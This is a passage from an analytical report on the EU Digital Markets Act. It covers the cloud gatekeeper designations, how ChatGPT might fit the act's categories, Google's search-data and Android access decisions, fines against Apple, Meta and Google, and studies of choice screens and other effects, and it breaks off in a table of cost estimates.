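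Amazon also disputes that the market is entrenched. It points to STACKIT's plan for an €11 billion data centre in Germany, expansion by Google and Oracle, and newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. These examples are good evidence that companies with enough capital can enter, but weaker evidence that existing AWS customers could move to them, which was the basis of much of the Commission's case. New AI projects might be different, because a customer starting from scratch has less to move. This makes the finding that AWS and Azure keep much of the new AI demand especially important, and Amazon will presumably contest it.

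In *When the Rules Don’t Fit, Europe Rewrites Them*, NetChoice, an American technology trade group, accuses the Commission of bypassing its own thresholds. The accusation is unfair as a reading of the law, since the DMA expressly allows designation below them. But it does identify a real problem, which is that designation becomes less predictable as the Commission relies more on investigations. A company can check whether it has 45 million users, but it can't check in the same way whether the Commission will consider its customers locked in.

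AWS also warned in June that designation risked deterring European investment and innovation, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. Nobody can test that prediction until the duties apply. The investment Amazon describes came after the DMA became law, but before any cloud company was sure of designation.

Microsoft's complaint about Google is harder to dismiss. Kirkwood gives global market shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. If Google Cloud is growing quickly, duties that bind only its two larger rivals might help it to catch up. That could be good for competition for some years but cause problems afterwards. By contrast, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the preliminary findings in its statement *Levelling The Playing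 Field for Cloud Services* and accused Amazon and Microsoft of exploiting their dominance to lock in customers and shut out competitors.

The DMA's duties may also not fit cloud computing well. Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of them with the sector in mind. Article 6(9), which requires continuous and real-time data portability, should help customers who want to leave, and Article 6(6) could help those who want to use another company's software on the same cloud. In November 2025, the Commission opened a third investigation to examine whether the existing duties can deal with unfair practices in the sector. Under the act's 18-month limit, its report is due in May 2027, a few weeks before Amazon and Microsoft must comply with them.

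### How a service leaves the list

A designation lasts until the Commission withdraws it. Article 4 requires the Commission to review each gatekeeper at least every three years. A company can ask for an earlier review if the facts have changed substantially, but its duties continue in the meantime.

Meta used this procedure for Facebook Marketplace, where people mostly sell second-hand goods to one another. The Commission had designated Marketplace in September 2023 as an intermediation service between businesses and consumers. Meta asked for a review in March 2024 and took measures to stop businesses from using it to sell to consumers. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and withdrew the designation on 23 April 2025, more than 13 months after the request.

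The outcome was reasonable, since a service with few business users is not much of a gateway for businesses. But Meta left the DMA's scope partly by keeping businesses out, which would be a perverse result for a service that businesses wanted to use. An AI company could likewise stay below the threshold for virtual assistants by admitting fewer developers. Article 13 forbids a company to split up a service to avoid the thresholds, but it is less clear that it would stop a company from being more selective about whom it admits. The Commission could still investigate such a company without relying on the thresholds.

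### Where ChatGPT fits

ChatGPT, for example, does not neatly match the DMA's list of services. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, 29 days after the DMA entered into force. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online content, but that does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA.

The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 regulation. The definition covers a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up on the web, even though it answers in prose. When it drafts a letter or answers from its model alone, it is not searching websites. The Commission could treat ChatGPT's search feature as a separate service, or it could decide that search is important enough to the product to classify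 all of ChatGPT as a search engine.

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. The first version of ChatGPT met only the first part of this definition, because it answered questions but gave no access to other services. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting people use other companies' apps inside a conversation. A person who asks ChatGPT to find a hotel and then uses a booking company's app within the chat is using a virtual assistant almost exactly as the act defines it.

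The definition of a virtual assistant does not require access to other services to be the product's main purpose. This weakens any argument by OpenAI that ChatGPT is neither a virtual assistant nor a search engine because most people use it for writing, coding or advice. ChatGPT as a whole probably fits better under "virtual assistant", and one part of it under "search engine".

OpenAI meets the size test whatever its European turnover, because investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October, several times the €75 billion threshold.

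User numbers are harder to establish. OpenAI reported under the Digital Services Act that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The two acts count users somewhat differently, but 120 million is far enough above the threshold to allow for that. The feature would also easily have 10,000 business users if every European company in its index counts as one.

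Whether the search feature is covered then depends on the three-year test. The feature had far too few users in 2024, so 2025 was the first year in which it could have met the user threshold. If its user numbers stay high enough, it will complete three years at the end of 2027. OpenAI would then have until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which would have until about early May to decide. The duties would apply around November 2028, four years after OpenAI launched the feature and six years after it launched ChatGPT.

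Two figures needed to assess ChatGPT as a virtual assistant are missing. The first is the number of people in the EU who use any part of the product each month, over three years. This number cannot be lower than the number who use ChatGPT's search feature, but the search figures are not enough to establish whether it passed 45 million in 2023 or 2024. The second is the number of European developers who offer their software through ChatGPT. There may also be a dispute over when the three years began, because ChatGPT could hardly have had an entrenched position as a virtual assistant before it became one.

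The Commission could avoid these problems by investigating ChatGPT as it investigated AWS. It would find some evidence of lock-in, since long-standing users have saved conversations and an assistant that remembers personal details. Developers who build apps for ChatGPT might also attract more users, who would attract more developers. But many people can switch to another chatbot in a minute, and several well-funded rivals offer similar products. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 and took as long as it did with cloud computing, duties would apply in the summer of 2028, only a few months earlier than through the search figures. Starting an investigation earlier would save more time, but the Commission would then have little evidence of an entrenched position.

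### Acting before a firm is entrenched

Article 17(4) of the DMA applies to a company that does not yet have an entrenched and durable position but will foreseeably have one in the near future. The Commission must still show that the company has a significant impact on the internal market and that its service is an important gateway. It may then impose only a limited set of the DMA's duties, and only those needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means.

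The selected obligations include data portability, businesses' access to the data they generate, and a ban on making it disproportionately difficult to cancel a service. They also include Article 6(7), the interoperability duty for operating systems and virtual assistants. For ChatGPT, these obligations could let users take their conversation history to a rival and let outside developers use the same functions as OpenAI's own services.

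Article 17(4) does not let the Commission impose the ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5), so the Commission could not use it to stop ChatGPT if it began to recommend OpenAI's own shopping service ahead of others. The omission is odd, because favouring its own services is one of the more obvious ways for a popular assistant to extend its position into another market. Lawmakers may have worried that the ban would stop a growing company from improving its product by adding to it.

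The larger difficulty is that the Commission would have to predict that a company will become entrenched in a market where the leading model changes within months, and defend that prediction in court. The designations of iPadOS, AWS and Azure were safer because each rested on a position that the Commission considered already entrenched. Microsoft's complaint about Google Cloud is in effect an argument for using Article 17(4), though Microsoft is unlikely to say so because it objects to its own designation.

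### Adding a new kind of service

If a product does not fit any of the ten categories, the EU has to change the law to cover it. The Commission first conducts a market investigation under Article 19 and must report within 18 months. It can then propose an amendment to the list, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the amendment.

The DMA took 21 months from proposal in December 2020 to adoption in September 2022. If an amendment took as long, it would be ready 39 months after the investigation began. Notification, designation and the six-month compliance period could add another ten months, for a total of about four years. A short amendment might pass more quickly than a new act, but one about AI would attract heavy lobbying.

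Changing the duties is easier than changing the list of covered service categories. After an investigation, the Commission can update some existing duties through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. It could use this power to adapt a portability duty to AI assistants, for example, but not to create a new category for AI models.

The DMA may not fully cover companies that sell access to their models. In Besanson's example, such a company slows its service to customers whose applications compete with its own. If a customer rents the model through AWS or Azure, the model may well count as part of a designated cloud service. If the same customer buys access directly from the developer, the DMA might not apply, since it is unclear whether selling a model's answers counts as cloud computing. The same conduct could then fall under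 different laws depending on how the customer bought access.

### Whether the list is flexible enough

In its April 2026 review, the European Commission concluded that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and does not need amendment. A sizeable group of respondents had asked for a revision, most often raising cloud computing and AI. The Commission replied that it was already using the act's flexibility in the cloud investigations and in proceedings on AI services' access to Google's Android and search data. It said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants and would consider updating the duties for AI. It also ruled out changing the designation criteria. The act does not require another review until 2029.

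Eight months later the Commission made its first cloud designations. It has given no comparable date for deciding on AI assistants.

The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate AI assistants now. The Commission has some legal room to do so, because the definition of a virtual assistant is broad and an investigation does not require three years of user figures. Waiting is also risky if people settle on one assistant and teach it their habits. But the Commission would need evidence that a particular assistant is a gateway for businesses, and popularity with consumers does not establish that. The number of European developers who depend on ChatGPT would be very useful evidence, but it is among the missing figures.

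The EU's list of covered services can plausibly include ChatGPT, even though lawmakers finished it just before ChatGPT appeared. They included virtual assistants when the leading examples were Siri and Alexa, and defined them by what they do. The International Center for Law & Economics sees the uncertain coverage of AI as a gap that undercuts the case for advance rules, but this definition may make the gap smaller than the timing of ChatGPT's release suggests.

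The slower parts have been the three-year test and the Commission's choice of when to investigate. Cloud computing was on the list from the beginning, AWS and Azure had led the market for well over a decade, and no new legislation was needed, yet the duties will take effect only in 2027. That delay may be tolerable for cloud services, because customers who are locked in today will probably still be locked in then. The same delay would do more damage in a market for AI assistants that was about to tip toward one dominant firm.

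## How a listed obligation becomes a change in a product

Once the Commission has designated a service, the gatekeeper has six months to make it comply with the DMA's duties. The company interprets each duty itself and doesn't need approval before making changes. If the Commission disagrees with the company's interpretation, it can negotiate, issue a specification decision, or open an investigation that may end in a fine.

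Google's duty to share search data has been through most of these steps. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give rival search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and which ones they click. Search engines use this data to learn which results are useful, and Google, with more than 90% of the European market, collects far more of it than anyone else. Google must offer the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise any personal data in it.

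### Google's first attempt

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020 and designated Google Search in September 2023. The duty became binding on 7 March 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Google opened a licensing programme for its search data one day earlier.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google released the programme's data once a quarter, one quarter late, so it was 4.5 months old on average when a buyer received it. The data showed which country a search came from but no more precise location. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months.

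That filter keeps common queries such as "weather Paris" but removes most unusual ones. A small search engine probably needs help most with the unusual queries, because it rarely sees them itself. According to the European Commission, Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Google also refused to supply the data to AI chatbots, and few if any rivals used it.

Gatekeepers must publish a compliance report every year, and the European Commission holds public workshops where rivals can comment on it. Most enforcement then happens through continuing talks with the gatekeeper and the companies that depend on it, which the Commission calls regulatory dialogue. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists some results. For example, Google stopped requiring a Gmail address to open a Google account and worked with Apple on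 a way to move data between Android phones and iPhones.

Those concessions probably did little harm to the companies' businesses. Useful search data, by contrast, could help a rival compete with Google's main business, and two years of talks did not produce a dataset that rivals wanted.

Dialogue has no deadline, unlike most of the formal steps:

| Step | Deadline or target | Observed duration |
|---|---|---|
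| Complying after designation | 6 months | 6 months for Google's first duties |
| Compliance report | 6 months after designation, then yearly | First reports in March 2024 |
| Regulatory dialogue | None | About 2 years on Google's search data |
| Specification decision | 6 months from opening | 6 months for Apple; 170 days for Google |
| Non-compliance decision | 12 months from opening (a target) | 13 months for Apple and Meta; 28 months for Google |
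| Court challenge | About 10 weeks to file; none for the judgment | More than 30 months for Apple's challenge to its designations |

### The search data Google must share

The Commission opened specification proceedings on search data and on Android on 27 January 2026. It published draft measures for comment in April and adopted both decisions on 16 July.

Google must now share much of the data it uses to improve its search engine. This includes the text of queries, the language and type of device, the addresses of the results people viewed, the position of each result on the page, and how people interacted with it. Google must supply the data about as quickly as its own systems receive it, as far as technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. Each recipient can have access for up to five years.

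The Commission also replaced Google's privacy filter. Google must remove names, account details and exact times, and separate each person's queries so nobody can read them as a history. It must then drop queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as full names, passwords and street addresses. Every user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

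Google's old filter counted people who had typed the same query, while the new one counts people who resemble the searcher. If only five people had ever asked how to fix a particular fault in an old dishwasher, the old filter would have removed the question. The new one can keep it if its words are common enough and each of the five people belongs to a large enough group.

Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets and may not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must check their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision sooner if a material fact changes, for example if new tests show that the anonymisation is weaker than it thought.

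### Why a chatbot can count as a search engine

Article 6(11) benefits companies that provide online search engines. Lawmakers wrote it before ChatGPT existed, but the act defines a search engine broadly enough to include a chatbot that searches the web. The Commission could therefore specify, without an amendment to the law, that chatbots with search functions are eligible. It did so partly to stop Google's advantage in search from spreading to its own chatbots.

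Recipients may use the data only to improve search. A chatbot developer could use it to choose which web pages its assistant consults before answering, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. The developer also may not use the data to build advertising profiles or to copy Google's results systematically.

To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out companies that only want the data, but they also seem to exclude some established AI companies, such as a five-year-old developer that added search to its chatbot last year. Even OpenAI would reach two years only in late 2026, if the two years are counted from the launch of ChatGPT's search feature in late 2024.

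The price must reflect the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return. Google may charge more in exceptional circumstances, for example when the recipient's search engine is large enough to meet the DMA's thresholds for gatekeepers. If ChatGPT's search feature keeps its present audience, Google could eventually charge OpenAI that higher price.

Google had until November 2026 to finalise the dataset and has until January 2027 to finalise the price. The European Commission says sharing must begin in January 2027. Applicants that have not passed an audit by then will have to wait.

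### What Google must open on Android

The Android decision applies the equal-access duty in Article 6(7). The European Commission divides the 11 features into four groups.

Two of them let a user start a rival assistant by holding down the home button or saying a wake phrase, which must work even when the screen is off.

A rival's assistant will get three kinds of access that help it tell what the user is doing. It will be able to search data that apps store on the phone, if the app and the user allow this. It will also be able to use live input from the microphone, camera and screen, and the tools that Google uses to offer suggestions unprompted. The assistant could then display a flight number when the user's partner asks about it in a message.

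The next three let the assistant act. It can ask an app to perform a defined task, such as sending an email. It can also operate an app by imitating a person's taps in a separate window, so it could order the items on a shopping list while the user does something else. Finally, it can change phone settings, such as screen brightness.

The last three concern computing resources. Rivals can use the AI models that come with Android, install their own models on the phone, and keep running in the background on the same terms as Google's services.

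Google must provide access for free, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. It may not obstruct access with awkward settings or limit it to the user's default assistant. Most of the changes must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at the same time.

If Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, it must offer the function to rivals as soon as its own services can use it. This requirement should keep the decision useful for longer than a fixed list of functions would.

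The final text is also less specific about technology than the April draft. *Keeping the gate* notes that the draft often required Google to open particular programming interfaces, the documented channels through which one program calls on another. For several features, the final version instead requires a result, such as the ability to register a wake phrase. The commentary describes this as a step backwards because outsiders can test an interface more easily than a general promise of equal access. That is a drawback, but a decision that named today's interfaces could become useless as soon as Google replaced them.

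### Privacy and security

An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it made mistakes or an attacker took control of it. Apple (2026) warned in its response that the draft measures could lead to accidental audio recording and create risks from access to data and control over apps. Apple is also a gatekeeper with the same duty, so it has an interest in how the Commission interprets that duty.

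The Commission made users' consent a condition of access. It also let Google set eligibility conditions for five of the most sensitive features: the three that let an assistant act, the search of stored app data, and the tools behind unprompted suggestions. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. It has four weeks to assess each application. Independent third parties will also be able to certify assistants.

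*Keeping the gate* argues that this gives Google too much power over its competitors. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to test objectively. Google approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm.

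The Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025. When it specified how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' smartwatches and headphones, it wrote that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which third parties benefit. The commentary's more plausible explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than accessories. That seems reasonable, since an assistant that can operate a banking app is more dangerous than a watch that displays notifications. But it doesn't explain why Google, the main competitor, should run the certification scheme, since an independent certifier that Google did not choose could have examined the same risks.

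### Google's court challenge

Google challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decisions would force the company to share people's private search history without sufficiently anonymising it and would weaken vital protections on Android. The Commission replied that both sets of measures contain robust safeguards. The search engine DuckDuckGo, which stands to benefit from the data, said an appeal would only give Google more time.

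The decision requires Google to break up each person's search history before sharing anything, so calling the shared data "search history" is misleading. But a single query can still reveal a lot. The filter for rare terms will have to catch such queries, and nobody outside the tests can yet say how often it will miss them.

Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). That order is the better candidate for suspension because, if Google won, it could close an Android feature again but might not be able to recover private data that had leaked.

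A suspension could harm rivals, however. Apple challenged its designations in 2023, and the court ruled against it on 8 July 2026, as iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports. If Google's case took as long and the order remained suspended throughout, rivals would not receive the data until at least the spring of 2029. Without a suspension, Google has to comply while it litigates, as Apple has been doing with its two specification decisions. Apple challenged both in court but let developers test easier accessory pairing in December 2025, nine months after the decisions.

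### Investigations and fines

Specification decisions carry no fines, so Google was not fined in those proceedings for offering a nearly useless dataset for more than two years. If Google ignores the decision, the Commission can open a non-compliance investigation, which can lead to fines under the DMA of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for certain repeat offences.

By April 2026, the Commission had opened four specification proceedings, two each against Apple and Google, and seven non-compliance investigations. Five of the seven began on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the duties took effect. Three of those five ended on 23 April 2025, when the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million and closed another case against Apple without finding a breach.

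The closed case was about browser choice and the removal of Apple's own apps. During the investigation, Apple improved the screen where iPhone users pick a browser, made other default settings easier to change, and let people delete Safari and the App Store.

Apple was fined for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Both companies went to court over their fines in July 2025. If users refuse to let Meta combine their data, the DMA entitles them to an equivalent service that uses less of it. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would offer one from 2026.

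Four investigations were still open in April 2026. Two of them ended on 23 July, when the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play could direct customers to other offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

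PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to change both practices. IntelliNews' *EU fines Google €890mn over search self-preferencing, Play Store rules* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said compliance was forcing the company to remove features such as live hotel and flight prices. In a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) on the search decision, industry groups welcomed the legal clarity but said it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice. Even after regulators find a breach and set a deadline, there may therefore be another dispute about the product's design.

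The third open case concerned Apple's terms for developers who distribute iPhone apps outside its App Store. Apple (2026) announced new terms on 18 August, effective from 1 October, and said they resolved its disagreements with the Commission on the subject. The Commission welcomed them and said it would monitor how Apple applied them, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). The Commission began the remaining investigation only in November 2025, to determine whether Google unfairly demotes news publishers' pages that carry content from commercial partners.

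The fines were small compared with the maximum, which for Apple would be tens of billions of euros. It is hard to say how much the fines contributed to the changes, because the companies also faced orders, further investigations and possible daily penalties.

### When a gatekeeper complies in name only

Apple's January 2024 terms show how a company can permit something and still make it unattractive. Apple agreed to allow rival app stores, as the DMA required, but introduced a fee for developers who accepted those terms. Xinhua reports that they owed €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A developer whose free app had two million such installations would have owed €500,000 a year, even if the app earned nothing. Under the October 2026 terms, Apple instead takes 5% of digital sales in apps installed from outside its store, so the same developer would owe nothing if the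 app had no digital sales.

Article 13 of the DMA is meant to prevent this sort of manoeuvre. It forbids any conduct that undermines effective compliance, whether through contracts, prices, technology or interface design. A gatekeeper also may not worsen its service for people who use their rights under the act, or make those rights unduly difficult to exercise. If Google let rivals use a wake phrase but showed a frightening warning each time, the Commission could object without needing a specific rule about warnings.

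The clause works like a standard inside a set of rules. Lawmakers did not have to predict every way a firm might evade a duty, but the Commission has to show that a particular design undermines the duty, which can take as long as any other investigation. The Commission can also respond to circumvention with a specification decision. This matters most for the duties in Article 5, including the one on steering customers to other offers, because the Commission cannot ordinarily issue specification decisions for those.

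### Updating the duties

If a problem lies in the duty itself, the Commission can use Article 12 to update the duties in Articles 5 and 6 by delegated act, without a new law. It may extend a duty to other listed services, groups of users or types of data, or specify how gatekeepers must perform it. The updated duty must address practices that are unfair or limit competition in the same way as those the original covers.

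For example, the duty to share search data applies only to search engines. The Commission could in principle use a delegated act to extend it to virtual assistants, so that a dominant assistant had to share anonymised data on the requests it received. The Commission could not use such an act to create a wholly new duty, such as a ban on exclusive partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

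The Commission must first carry out a market investigation, which can take up to 18 months. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the member states have two months to object, which they can extend by two more. The full procedure could therefore take 22 months, plus drafting time. The cloud computing investigation is the first of this kind, and any resulting update is unlikely before the second half of 2027. A specification decision under the existing duty was much faster for AI assistants on Android.

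### Where the time went

On the current schedule, the DMA's first AI-specific effects will come in January 2027, when chatbots can begin to receive search data. That is a little over six years after the Commission proposed the act and about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Access to Android should follow in the summer of 2027.

Legislation took up only part of that time. The search-data duty had been binding for almost 23 months before the Commission opened proceedings. The decision then took less than six months, and Google had about six more to comply. Two-thirds of the delay after March 2024 therefore came before the proceedings opened. If the Commission had given up on dialogue after one year, rivals might have had the data by the spring of 2026.

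The same calculation is less fair for Android because some of the features are newer than the duty. Google introduced Magic Cue, which makes unprompted suggestions, in August 2025. By the deadline of 1 August 2027, Article 6(7) will have bound Google for almost 41 months, but rivals will have waited about two years for equivalent access to Magic Cue. Lawmakers did not have to foresee Magic Cue for the duty to cover it, but establishing what Google had to provide took a separate proceeding.

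## What the Digital Markets Act has changed for rivals, users and product launches

Gatekeepers have changed many of their products since March 2024, but a new option does little for competition if nobody uses it. People also change their habits for reasons unrelated to the DMA. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that measure what people do and compare the EU with countries where the DMA doesn't apply. The two most informative studies so far cover browsers and online maps, not AI assistants.

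### Browser choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a browser from a list instead of leaving them with the one that came with their device. European authorities made Microsoft offer one in 2010 and used the remedy again in the Android case in 2020, as Vasquez Duque (2026) recounts in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*. The DMA made choice screens a standing duty, and Apple and Google had to show them for browsers from March 2024.

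*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. Its difference-in-differences method assumes that Firefox use would have followed similar trends in both groups without the act. For example, if use rose by 20% in the EU and 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be about 14% (1.20 / 1.05 ≈ 1.14).

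From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use was about 113% higher on iOS than it would have been without choice screens, but only 12% higher on Android. Most of Firefox's mobile users in the EU use Android, so the overall increase was 26%.

The gap probably reflects how many people saw a browser choice screen. Apple showed one to existing users when they opened Safari after a software update. Google showed one mainly on new or reset phones, and only if Chrome was the default browser. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen.

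The design of the choice screen may also have mattered. In December 2024, during the Commission's investigation, Apple removed the first version's "Not Now" button, made people scroll through the whole list, and put the browser they downloaded in Safari's place on the home screen. The estimated effect on iOS grew from 59% in the tenth month to 98% in the thirteenth. The study can't isolate the effect of any single design feature, but the timing suggests that enforcement added to the effect of the original duty.

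Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the study's authors. The larger problem is that the data cover only Firefox, so they don't show which browsers lost users. A small browser can double its use while the market leader loses only a small fraction of its users. Vasquez Duque warns that people have misread an earlier study of Android as proof that choice screens can significantly reduce a dominant firm's market share, and the Firefox result could easily be misread the same way.

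The evidence for other browsers is weaker. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its review of the DMA, cites a 250% surge in new users of the browser Aloha. The company reported that figure itself, without a comparison group, and it includes people who tried the browser but didn't keep it. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* also counts choices, not continued use. For search engines, the Commission says that Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo have gained users since choice screens appeared, but it gives no comparison with countries outside the EU.

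### Google Maps without the links

Google used to put a clickable map at the top of its results when somebody searched for a shop or restaurant. The map led to Google Maps, which gave Google an advantage over other mapping services. In January 2024, to comply with the DMA, Google began removing these links to Google Maps from desktop searches in the EU.

*Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with 27 others in the year before and the year after the change. People mostly found another way to reach Google Maps. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU, and visits to Google Maps did not change significantly. Neither Bing Maps nor any other rival clearly gained.

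The change therefore made users do some extra work without measurably helping competitors. Google removed its own links, though it could have shown rival maps beside its own or let people choose a mapping service. It also kept a "directions" button that still led to its own service. Removing a link does little for a rival if users don't know that the rival exists or don't think it is as good.

Google also removed some links to its own shopping and flight services from its search results and gave comparison sites more prominence. Hotels, airlines and shops complained that this pushed their websites down the page. According to the European Commission, one trade association said some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid search traffic, and small hospitality businesses reported declines of 20% to 30% in web traffic or direct sales.

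Those losses may be real, but the figures come from the affected industries and have no comparison group. Some of the losses may also have other causes. Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in the EU in March 2025, and publishers say these also reduce clicks. Even if the DMA caused all of the lost traffic, some of it probably went to comparison and booking sites, which the act was meant to help. A small hotel could end up paying commission to Booking.com, itself a gatekeeper's service, for a guest who would once have booked directly.

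In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission replied that friction for users is likely to be temporary and is sometimes necessary to give them a real choice. It added that gatekeepers' design decisions can also cause friction. The study of Google Maps supports the point about design, since Google had less disruptive options. It offers less support for the claim that friction is temporary, because the increase in searches is an average over the first year.

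### New options and their uptake

Many users refuse when gatekeepers ask permission to combine their personal data from different services. The refusal rate is more than 45% for some gatekeepers and reaches 90% in some situations. Even though the Commission has no comparison group, these refusals are direct evidence that people use the option to refuse. They are not evidence that any rival has benefited.

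How a company words the question also affects how many people refuse. Meta introduced its option of less personalised advertising in January 2026, and the Commission had not yet assessed how many people were choosing that option when it published its review.

Few people seem to use data portability, which lets them move their information to another service. The European Commission counts thousands of users, while a single service needs 45 million to meet the DMA's threshold. It also counts about 40 outside companies that have connected to gatekeepers' systems. One of them, Fabric, lets people share their data with AI services so that an assistant doesn't have to learn about them from scratch. This could matter a great deal for competition between assistants, but the Commission doesn't say how many people have tried it.

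Before the DMA, iPhone owners could install apps only from Apple's App Store. At least five other stores have since opened, including the Epic Games Store and AltStore PAL. Public figures on their use are scarce, but Epic reported that the share of people who gave up while installing its store fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. Epic has fought Apple over app stores for years, and it compared only the rates before and after the change, but the simpler process is a plausible cause of such a sudden drop.

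Messaging has changed more slowly. Meta published terms for connecting other services to WhatsApp in March 2024, and the first two services, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. People who use a new messaging app can now reach WhatsApp users without persuading them to switch, which weakens one of the strongest network effects in digital markets. The Commission has published no user numbers for either app, so it is unclear how many people use this option.

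Developers can also request access to operating system functions. Apple received 102 such requests between May and December 2025 and reported releasing solutions in response to 22. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because Android was already more open than iOS in some respects. Still, judging by these figures, AI developers would probably have waited a long time for access if the Commission had relied on individual requests instead of issuing its Android decision.

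### AI features that arrive late or not at all

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, in June 2026, but said iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple said regulators had not accepted any of its proposals for introducing Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for a later release.

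The DMA appears to be the legal reason for the delay of Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple planned to offer it there on Macs and Vision headsets, where the same privacy law applies. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not those of the Mac and the headset. Users in China also had to wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), so not every delay to the product comes from the DMA.

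But the act doesn't ban Siri AI, as long as rival assistants get equal access to the features it uses. Apple's own account is not enough to tell whether it had good security reasons for limiting that access or preferred to withhold the product rather than share its advantages.

The delay leaves users without an assistant built into their phones, although they can still install ChatGPT or another chatbot as an app. Rivals gain little, because they can't claim equal access to a feature that Apple doesn't offer in the EU. Their only benefit is competing against a weaker Siri. On Android, users got Google's AI features sooner, but competitors had to wait for access.

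Apple's earlier delay was shorter. Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of generative AI features, launched in the United States in October 2024 and reached iPhones and iPads in the EU at the end of March 2025. Apple blamed the DMA for that delay too. However, the March update was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language anyway. Five months is therefore a fair measure of the delay for English speakers but overstates the DMA's effect on everyone else.

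Other AI products have reached the EU late because of privacy law. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025, and repealing the DMA would not have brought it sooner.

The Commission expects compliance to become cheaper as gatekeepers learn to design products with the act in mind. Siri AI is a discouraging early example. Apple introduced it more than two years after the duties took effect and still had no version it was willing to release on European phones.

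### Who paid for the estimates

Most estimates of the act's total costs and benefits come from interested parties. CCIA, a trade association whose members include several gatekeepers, paid for studies of lost revenue and compliance costs. It also paid for a consumer survey, reported in Brussels Signal's *'EU's Digital Markets Act makes internet worse,' most Europeans say* (2025). Apple commissioned a study of app prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU regulation fails to provide economic benefits for consumers, study shows* (2025). The Commission made its own forecasts in 2020, before the act existed.

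*Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2026) examined several of these figures for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Companies on both sides of the argument supported the project, including Apple, Google, Mozilla and DuckDuckGo.

| Result | Paid for by | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses lose €8.5 billion to €114 billion in revenue a year | CCIA | Economic model that depends heavily on its assumptions | Feasey and colleagues |
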